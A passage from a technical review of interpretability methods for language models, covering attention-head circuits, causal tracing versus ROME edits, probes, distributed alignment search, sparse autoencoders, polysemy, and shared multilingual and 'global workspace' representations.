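Four mover heads in GPT-2 Medium help to copy a name, copy a colour and supply a capital city. A researcher who had tested only the name task might call them "name heads", another case of false specificity. In the capital task, earlier MLPs build up information about the country, and the mover heads extract the capital from it. All three uses can be described as moving information from an earlier word to the end of the text, so these heads look more like hubs than like polysemantic units with unrelated jobs.

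Other heads are harder to classify. One inhibition head both redirects the mover heads and slightly lowers the score of the word it attends to. The negative mover head is the most important head for the final choice between names, but in the colour task it attends mostly to the first word of the prompt and has little effect. A researcher who studied only colours would probably have left it out of the circuit, although forcing it to attend to the wrong colours improves the answers considerably.

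Another mover head has a general role in copying, but it attends too strongly to the word "brown" and promotes it even when it is the wrong answer. This causes a large share of the errors. Tests that used only names would not reveal the bias, and testing only on brown objects would exaggerate the head's importance.

These examples come from four tasks in one fairly small model. To show that a head found in two circuits has unrelated roles, a researcher would also have to trace what it reads and what it affects in each task, and then check that no single operation accounts for both roles.

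### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a model stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed it alongside ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. They used the average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing an individual fact predicts where editing it will work best.

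They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle". In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean output of a few neighbouring MLPs and measured the tracing effect, which is the fraction of the lost probability that returned. If the probability rose to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

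Next, they used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the maximum possible increase. If layers with a large tracing effect store the fact, edits there should score higher.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success on its own, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

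Part of the reason may be that ROME left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when they made editing as similar as possible to tracing, by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

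Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Causal tracing would then show which layers store the fact in the original model, while editing would show which layers can be made to supply a different answer. The researchers do not conclude that tracing is useless, since it correctly drew attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words.

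#### Later evidence

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing, gradient attribution and ablation of the MLPs gave closely matching results for where recall took place, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. In LLaDA, layers with larger tracing effects were also better to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, they were not necessarily the best to edit, which fits the earlier finding.

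The LLaDA result contradicts Hase and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. It comes from comparing how tracing and editing vary from layer to layer, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether differences between individual facts at a given layer predict the success of an edit. Tracing could identify a generally suitable range of layers and still fail to show which layer is best for a particular fact.

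*Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a specialised version of it to distinguish where information takes effect from which weights produce it. According to the paper, activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, such as a point where several signals come together, but finding the weights that produce it requires a separate test of the weights themselves.

It is also unsafe to infer from a successful edit where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) by changing the activity of attention heads. Interventions on randomly chosen heads worked about as well as those on heads that a localisation method had selected. Researchers therefore need to compare a successful edit with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere before treating it as evidence about location.

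## Looking for directions instead of single units

Most of the methods described so far score one unit or component at a time, so they can miss a concept that lies along a direction involving many units. There are infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs a rule for choosing among them. Linear probes, sparse probes, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders each use a different rule, and they differ in whether they need labelled examples and whether they test if the network uses the directions they find.

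### Linear probes

A linear probe gives every unit a weight, adds up the weighted activity and turns the total into a probability. To find French text, for example, a researcher labels each input z = 1 if it is French and z = 0 if it is not. The probe's estimate is p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise

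loss = −Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

Suppose French raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1, while the length of the text shifts both units together with a standard deviation of 5. With 240 inputs per set, each unit alone has a t-statistic of only about 2.2. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the effect of length and leaves a clear difference of 2 between the sets.

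According to Barez and colleagues, researchers popularised probes around 2016, mostly to find out which grammatical properties they could recover from a layer. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to pick out individual neurons.

### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe minimises the same loss but gives non-zero weight to at most k units. With k = 1 it finds the single best unit, and raising k shows how many units are needed to classify well. Finding the best set is difficult because there are so many possible sets, about 4.8 billion sets of three in a layer with 3,072 neurons.

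Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, made the search manageable by first keeping only the neurons whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For small k, they then used an algorithm that can prove it has found the best set of k neurons among these. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

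The first step compares each neuron's average activation between the classes, so it can discard a neuron that helps only in combination with others. In the French example, a third neuron that responded only to length would have the same average activation in both classes, but either of the other two would be much more informative with its activation subtracted.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions that have a particular effect on the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in transformed coordinates.

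Suppose a network stores a subject's grammatical number, s (1 for plural, −1 for singular), and a sentence's tense, t (1 for present, −1 for past), in two units as (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2. The units are at 1.41 and 0 for a present-tense sentence with a plural subject, and at −1.41 and 0 for a past-tense sentence with a singular subject. Copying unit 1 from the second sentence into the first changes both number and tense, and copying unit 2 changes nothing. If the researcher instead rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, copies only s, and rotates back, the units are at 0 and −1.41, which represents a singular subject in the present tense.

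To find this rotation with DAS, the researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might follow, then searches for where the network carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". For two-digit addition, the algorithm might have a variable for carrying the one, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the researcher copies the variable from the second sum into the first, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. DAS adjusts the directions by gradient descent so that copying the network's activity along them produces the same answers as the algorithm. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match.

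*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this gradient-based search and found perfect alignments in both of its experiments. The researcher still had to try different numbers of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced those manual trials with a mask that the method learns along with the rotation.

### Sparse autoencoders

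A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions without being told which concepts to look for. It turns the activations h into feature values f = ReLU(Wh + c), then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, ĥ = Df + b. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises having many features active at once. Newer versions limit the number of active features in other ways. There are usually many more features than units.

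In the pentagon from the toy models, for example, two units store five features, and feature D sets the units to −0.81 and −0.59. Suppose the autoencoder has one direction for each feature, and computes each feature's value by taking the dot product of h with that direction, multiplying by 1.45 and subtracting 0.45. When D is active at full strength, its value is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The neighbouring features C and E each get 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45, which is about 0, and ReLU sets the negative values of A and B to 0. The autoencoder therefore recovers D, which the positive contrast on single units missed.

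| Method | Labels | Does it test causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One for each input | No |
| k-sparse probe | One for each input | No |
| DAS | The expected answer after each swap | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, though somebody has to interpret the features | Only if a researcher then changes a feature and measures the output |

### Which concepts one neuron could carry

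Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) to detect more than 100 properties of text. The models are small by current standards and belong to one family, but the study remains one of the clearest comparisons between concepts represented by one neuron and concepts represented by several.

Single neurons did best on properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, being in the programming language Go or coming from a patent. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. One neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Other text was almost unaffected, so the neuron was specific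 to French in both models, but the largest model hardly depended on it.

Detecting a compound word usually took several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases, such as "social security", whose words mean something different when they appear apart. Many single neurons seemed to detect a phrase almost perfectly in the probing data, but in a larger body of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" but otherwise responded to different phrases. Adding their activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from the rest of the text, because no other phrase activated all three strongly. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. The weights in the first quarter of the layers also had the pattern expected from toy models of superposition.

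A concept can need several neurons without being in superposition. A model could identify a living female footballer by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". It could also recognise athletes with one neuron for each sport. In both cases, a single-neuron probe would do badly and a larger probe would do well, just as with "social security". A researcher can identify the athlete case by checking whether each person activates one of the neurons or all of them, but this check does not distinguish superposition from a combination of properties, as in the footballer example.

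#### How the probing data can mislead

A probing dataset can easily miss a neuron's rare uses. Suppose that in a million tokens of text, a neuron is active on 100 tokens in the titles of scientific papers and on 150 other tokens. Titles account for only 40% of its activity. But a dataset with the 100 title tokens and 1,000 others chosen at random would contain, on average, 0.15 of the other 150 active tokens, so the neuron would look like a nearly perfect title detector. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron like this. Its F1 score, which combines the share of titles it detected with the share of its detections that were titles, was above 0.95, but titles explained less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings.

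Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but this varied by concept. Some facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, while the number of neurons needed for parts of speech hardly changed with size. A larger model may also split a concept, for example by having separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet instead of one neuron for words in capitals. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons than in a smaller model.

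### Units, learned features and supervised directions compared

Gurnee and colleagues measured what a probe could read. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) instead measures whether changing a set of units or directions changes the output as expected. It compares DAS with single residual stream coordinates, which the paper calls neurons, and with features from publicly available sparse autoencoders. As a baseline, it also swaps the whole activation vector.

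One task uses multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the colour of a box that the prompt has just described as brown. In one example, the right answer is the fourth of choices A to D, and in another it is the second of choices Q to T. If the researcher copies only the position of the right answer from the second question into the first, the model should answer "B". If the researcher copies the answer's letter instead, the model should answer "R". A method therefore has to separate the answer's position from its letter, although the two usually vary together.

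Mueller and colleagues used labelled examples to learn on/off masks that select the useful single units and autoencoder features. All the methods except the whole-vector swap therefore used labels, but only DAS could use them to learn the directions themselves. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, averaged over the layers.

| Variable | DAS | Selected units | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
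|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carrying the one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

The benchmark reports 16 such scores for each method across Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. The averages are 71.5 for DAS, 64.4 for selected units, 57.5 for autoencoder features and 50.1 for the whole vector. The autoencoder features scored below the units in all 16 cases, by 1 to 14 points.

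The smallest gaps may be noise. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that its own scores and those of Mueller and colleagues come from single runs. When it repeated one of its experiments three times, the scores varied by 0.9 points either way. But noise of that size would not explain why the autoencoders score lower in every case.

DAS scored higher partly because it could fit its directions to the variable, and Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference for methods that learn directions without labels. Its advantage shrinks or disappears at each method's best layer. When the variable was the answer to the science questions in Gemma-2, selected units reached 99% at their best layer and DAS reached 94%. Swapping the whole vector reached 100%, because a swap near the end of the model transfers the answer itself.

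None of the methods found good evidence that the models carry the one. In Gemma-2, every method scored at about chance. The models may not use a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that no set of straight directions can isolate.

The sparse autoencoders tested here gave no advantage over the original coordinates when researchers knew what to look for and had labels. The benchmark covers only variables that researchers already have in mind, but autoencoders can also be used to look for concepts that nobody has thought to label.

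#### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve on these scores. In the part about variables, one team entered two methods and made significant gains by projecting the activations into fewer dimensions and using nonlinear functions. Nonlinear methods may find variables that DAS cannot, but their good scores are harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible function can do part of the computation itself.

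*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and learns separate directions within each one, without labels. With the same masking procedure on the multiple-choice and city tasks, its method consistently beat the other unsupervised methods and was often competitive with supervised ones. The autoencoders' poor results may therefore reflect a weakness of that kind of dictionary more than a general limit on learning without labels.

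### Words with several meanings

A neuron that is active on "bank" both as a lender and as the side of a river may be responding only to the word, even though it looks polysemantic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning by comparing MLP activity at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
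|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "plant" (factory) in both | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (living thing) |
| **Different word** | "plant" (factory) and "works" | "plant" (factory) and "river" |

One study used 407 nouns and verbs to test nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. In every model, two sentences that used the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than two sentences that used different words with the same meaning. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two patterns align, was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning.

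The researchers summarise the difference as

ratio = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

If a shared word adds W to the similarity and a shared meaning adds M, this ratio equals (W − M)/(W + M). It was 0.45 in the largest model, so the shared word accounted for nearly three-quarters of the added similarity. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%.

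Some of this effect is unavoidable, because every occurrence of a word enters the model with the same token representation, which remains part of the residual stream. The ratio for these initial representations was between 0.71 and 0.89, and it was well below that model's initial value in the deeper layers of every model for which the paper gives both figures. This suggests that the models gradually dilute the word's identity, although Ait Hou and Hwa emphasise that most of them had a slightly higher ratio in the first layer than in the token representations. Most of the models also process text from left to right, so their representation of "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot reflect the later words that settle its meaning.

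The finding still affects counts of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa adjusted a standard polysemanticity score to account for neurons that detect particular words, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons flagged in GPT-2 lost the label, which they consider a conservative estimate. Some apparent polysemanticity is therefore a response to a shared word form, but most of the flagged neurons kept the label. In Wilam's Python study, two uses of "for" likewise shared neurons partly because they shared a word.

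#### Blended meanings in sparse autoencoders

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked at autoencoder features that were active for words with several meanings. They tested only GPT-2 and Pythia-410M for this, and found that 18% to 36% of those features, depending on the layer and autoencoder, responded about equally to both meanings. Enlarging the GPT-2 dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features barely changed the share.

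The classification is rather noisy because there were only about ten sentences for each meaning. A feature counted as blending two meanings if the difference between them was less than half a standard deviation. With so few sentences, a feature with a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be wrongly counted as blending them about a quarter of the time.

One GPT-2 feature responded equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on 47.5% of inputs. Its automatically generated label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is clearly wrong. The paper's explanation, that the feature encodes word form, is also doubtful because these words have no form in common. The feature may just be active on a wide range of text.

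#### The effect on knowledge edits

Editing neurons that respond to every meaning of a word may alter more than one of those meanings. The researchers tested this with ROME, the editing method from the causal tracing studies. They changed what a model predicts for one meaning of a word and measured whether the other meaning stayed the same. Ordinary edits had a selectivity score of 0.519. Editing only the neurons that distinguish the meanings raised it to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.002). Editing the neurons that do not distinguish them gave a score of 0.512, only slightly below that of ordinary edits.

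The filter also needs sentences labelled by meaning. The researchers instead tried to isolate word form with 20 directions, and report that removing them greatly reduced the gap between shared words and shared meanings. But they also report that similarity rose for shared words and fell for shared meanings, which would have widened the gap, so one of these results must have the wrong sign.

### What a search for directions can still miss

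#### Information the network does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network stores numbers along a straight line so that it can add them. A linear probe could separate numbers above 50 from those below, even if the network never makes that comparison. Restricting the probe to a few neurons makes it less likely to fit noise, but does not solve this problem.

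Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from saying that it is present in the network's activity to explaining what the network computes. A successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale, and stronger claims need an intervention.

DAS does intervene, but a perfect score does not show that the variable is a basic part of the network. An experiment in the first DAS paper tested whether a network represents lexical entailment, the relation between a word such as "dog" and a more general one such as "animal". The alignment was perfect, yet the representation could be broken down into separate parts for the identity of each word. A second variable, for whether two things are equal, could not be broken down this way.

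#### Dictionaries that split and merge concepts

A sparse autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several, which weakens a later contrast between two sets of inputs. Suppose a French feature rises by three standard deviations on every French input, which gives a t of about 33 with 240 inputs per set. If a larger dictionary replaces it with ten features, each active on a different tenth of the French inputs, each feature's t is about 2.8. A rule that keeps the highest scores could then miss French, although the dictionary as a whole represents it well.

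A dictionary can also merge concepts, as when one feature responds to both meanings of "bank". This is a mistake if the dictionary is meant to list meanings, but reasonable if it is meant to list words.

Good scores on the usual tests do not prove that the network itself uses the learned directions. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. An untrained or nearly untrained autoencoder is therefore a useful baseline, like Wilam's network with random weights.

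*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) warns that forcing sparsity, so that only a few features are active, can make a method overlook parts of a mechanism that are spread out or inactive.

#### Whatever both categories share

A contrast between two categories still misses any feature that is equally active on both, even when it compares features instead of units. DAS, like other forms of patching, cannot find a variable that has the same value in both inputs of every pair.

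With a dictionary, a researcher can avoid this problem by listing the features that are strongly active on both categories instead of those that differ. But the list can omit activity that is the same on all inputs, because an autoencoder can store it in its constant term, b, which is not part of any feature. The dictionary would then miss a unit that always stays near 5.0, just as the t-test did.

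### The case for reading neurons directly

Some researchers still prefer MLP neurons to learned directions. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so finding them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. They are also the same for everyone who studies the model, whereas two autoencoders trained on it can learn different dictionaries. Single neurons are also more likely than residual stream coordinates to have their own meaning, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

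The usual objection to using neurons as units of explanation is that polysemantic neurons make explanations long and messy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that this depends on how researchers measure importance. With RelP, a more accurate attribution method, circuits made of MLP neurons can be about as small and faithful as circuits made of learned features. The evidence for this claim comes from the paper's experiments on subject–verb agreement. The paper also tests RelP on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, but that test doesn't support the claim because the circuits there consist of whole attention heads and MLPs.

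A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. Each of the "social security" neurons would belong to a circuit for that phrase, but its activity on other text would suggest many unrelated functions. The benchmark also gives some support to directions, since DAS usually did better than selected units, but those units were residual stream coordinates, not MLP neurons. A fairer test of neurons would compare DAS with a mask over MLP neurons, using the same variables and labels for both.

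## Representations shared by many kinds of content

Several groups have looked for what different kinds of content share inside language models, and concluded that the models contain hubs. They have meant at least three things by this. The first is that one unit, such as an attention head, serves many categories. The second is that the model reuses one feature in many contexts, even if every unit that carries the feature also has other uses. The third is that many kinds of content pass through one shared space, where an English sentence, its Chinese translation and a picture of the same scene all produce similar activity.

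Whether a contrast finds any of these depends on what the researcher compares.

| Kind of hub | Example | A contrast that would miss it | A contrast that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit serves many categories | A head that copies names in novels and court judgments | Novels and court judgments | Text with a name to copy and text without one |
| One feature recurs in many contexts | A feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 | Sums and tables that both require this addition | Sums that require this addition and other sums |
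| Many kinds of content share a space | "Big" produces similar activity in English and Chinese | English and Chinese | "Big" and "small", in both languages |

The comparisons in the last column work only if the researcher has already guessed what the categories share.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's early layers convert every kind of input into a common representation of its meaning, the middle layers work on that representation, and the last layers convert the result into the required language or format. The name comes from the theory that the anterior temporal lobe is a hub for meaning in the brain.

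*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) deals with separate language and vision models, whose internal directions approximately agree after a rotation. Wu and colleagues' hypothesis concerns a single model, where they look for a match that needs no rotation.

#### Measuring similarity

They used 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the network's activity at the last token of a sentence and at the last token of its translation. They then subtracted the average similarity between sentences that were not translations of each other.

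The subtraction is necessary because even unrelated inputs can look very similar. Suppose every input produces the same activity of length 3, perhaps because of outlier units, plus its own part of length 1 at right angles to the shared activity. Two inputs whose own parts are unrelated then have a similarity of 0.9. If their own parts have a similarity of 0.5, the overall similarity rises only to 0.95.

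Translations were more similar than this baseline in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English text, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mix of languages.

A localiser that compared the English sentences with their translations would have missed this result, because it would find only units whose activity differs between languages, such as those whose activity indicates which language the text is in.

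Wu and colleagues found similar matches between images and captions, between sounds and their labels, and between sums written in digits and in words. For example, the representation of "5+3" was closer to that of "two plus six" than to those of sums with other totals. This could partly reflect the size of the numbers, because the sums they used had equal totals only when their numbers were fairly close.

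A stricter test compared sentences with a logical notation that states who did what. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the researchers made a false version by swapping the two names. Both versions contain the same words, but the activity produced by the sentence was closer to that produced by the true version. BLOOM did little better than chance.

#### Changing the shared activity

Similar activity could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. They took the difference between Llama-3's activity on "Good" and on "Bad" in a middle layer, and added a multiple of it at the start of Spanish and Chinese texts. This changed how positive the continuations were, and differences taken from English words worked about as well as those taken from words in the text's own language. The difference between "Good" and "Bad" compares two meanings within one language,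 so using it on text in another language tests whether the languages share the direction from "Bad" to "Good".

In the arithmetic test, the model had to complete an equation such as "4=1+". The researchers changed the activity at the plus sign by the difference between "two" and "three", hoping for "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3". At the best intervention strength, this worked in more than 90% of 846 cases. They interpret the extra "+1" as evidence that the intervention changed the model's reasoning. But once the model has written "4=1+2", the unfinished equation is part of its input, and it can balance the equation as it would without the intervention. The test mainly shows that an English number word can change which digit the model writes.

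Wu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in a test with colours. They showed Chameleon, a model that accepts images, two colours at once and overwrote the activity for one of them, using the English word for a third colour. If the word had simply made the model more likely to write that colour's name, it should have affected the answers about both colours. They report that the model reliably gave the intended answers.

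### Features that several languages share

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines individual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. This approach can identify the features that languages have in common, which comparing whole patterns of activity does not do. The researchers trained a dictionary of 30 million features to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, then traced how the features affected each other and the answer on particular prompts. They found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, so their results show that shared features exist but not how common they are.

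In one set of prompts, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Only ten had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts, so the influence of the shared features varied by language.

They then replaced one group of features at a time:

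- When they replaced the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The synonym features came from an English prompt.
- When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- When they replaced the early features that identify the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

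The synonym features took over only at about four times their usual activity, which is unnaturally strong. But the threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if the languages use the same mechanism.

Contrasting French and English prompts would have found the features that identify the language and cancelled out the antonym features. Comparing requests for antonyms with requests for synonyms would have found the antonym features, and repeating that comparison in each language would have shown that the two languages share them.

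To test how widely features are shared across languages, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translations. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more widely shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

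### An addition feature outside arithmetic

The same study describes a feature that the model reuses for very different subjects. The researchers found it by tracing how the model calculates 36 + 59. The feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

The feature was also active on an astronomical table in which an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and on academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 appeared in 1995. To write that year, a model therefore has to add 36 to 1959, even though the citation isn't written as a sum.

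To test whether the citation depends on the feature, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The model then wrote 1998 instead of 1995, as they expected, since 9 + 9 = 18 ends in 8. The model therefore uses the same feature in at least two settings, explicit sums and citations.

An arithmetic localiser would probably miss the feature, even if it scored features instead of units. Only two in every 100 random sums add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. If the feature has strength a on those sums and is otherwise inactive, its activation across random sums has a mean of 0.02a and a standard deviation of 0.14a. Comparing 100 sums with 100 ordinary sentences would give an expected t of about 1.4, even though the feature is important for the sums that activate it.

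A reused feature does not always have the same effect. When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for adding 4 and 5 promote the output "9". According to the researchers' diagram, other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model also passes the 9 to that step. The researchers present this as a suggestion about how the model reuses its circuits, not as an established mechanism.

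### A shared workspace for concepts

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers looked for a hub that carries concepts of almost any kind. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, information becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that many brain processes can read. The theory is about conscious access, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they checked key results in two other Claude models.

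#### Finding directions through their effect on words

The researchers did not begin with a contrast. They looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at one token in that layer, and h_final is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Each entry in J measures how much a small change in one component of h changes one component of h_final. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of what is specific to any one text.

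Multiplying J by the matrix that produces the token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at some point. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active above chance at once, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity. J-space is the researchers' name for the set of patterns that combine a few such directions.

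#### Swapping one concept for another

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

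A hub should also supply the same concept to different operations. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China. They repeated this with months, animals and numbers, using 16 operations in total. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

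The method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so changing them should be expected to alter its output. The spider test is less circular because the swap replaces one animal with another, while the answer is a number. The direction for "spider" might still contain a little information about the answer, 8, so the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the animal.

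#### Comparing the J-space with an ordinary contrast

The researchers also located each unstated concept without the J-lens. They averaged the activity over several prompts that implied the concept, such as different clues to China, and subtracted the average over all the concepts. This method contrasts one category with the rest, using a whole pattern of activity instead of single units.

The researchers split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space activity at its original level, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. A contrast between concepts would therefore have pointed towards the hub, but most of the direction it found would have had little effect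 of its own on the answer.

A representation can be active in several tasks but affect the output in only some of them. In one experiment, a model read passages in languages such as Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was active about as often when the model had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the language and author the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Comparing the direction's activity across tasks could not have revealed this difference.

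#### What depends on the workspace

The researchers next removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. With the most extensive removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, and performance on translation, summarising and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements barely changed, so a great deal of the model's processing does not depend on these directions.

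The study also provides evidence that single components can act as hubs. The researchers selected the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most strongly and accurately copy J-lens directions from one token to another. When the model had to report a concept that the researchers had added to its activity, zeroing these heads lowered its success rate from 54% to 9%. Zeroing random heads in the same layers did not lower it. A contrast between subjects, such as sport and cookery, would tend to miss these heads.

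#### Replications and objections

Anthropic invited outside comments on the work, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models have a shared working memory for intermediate results, but less sure about its detailed properties.

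Nanda also considers an alternative explanation for the results on questions with an unstated step. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris, without first identifying France. Swapping France would then work because it also changes part of the representation of Paris. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely, but on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept.

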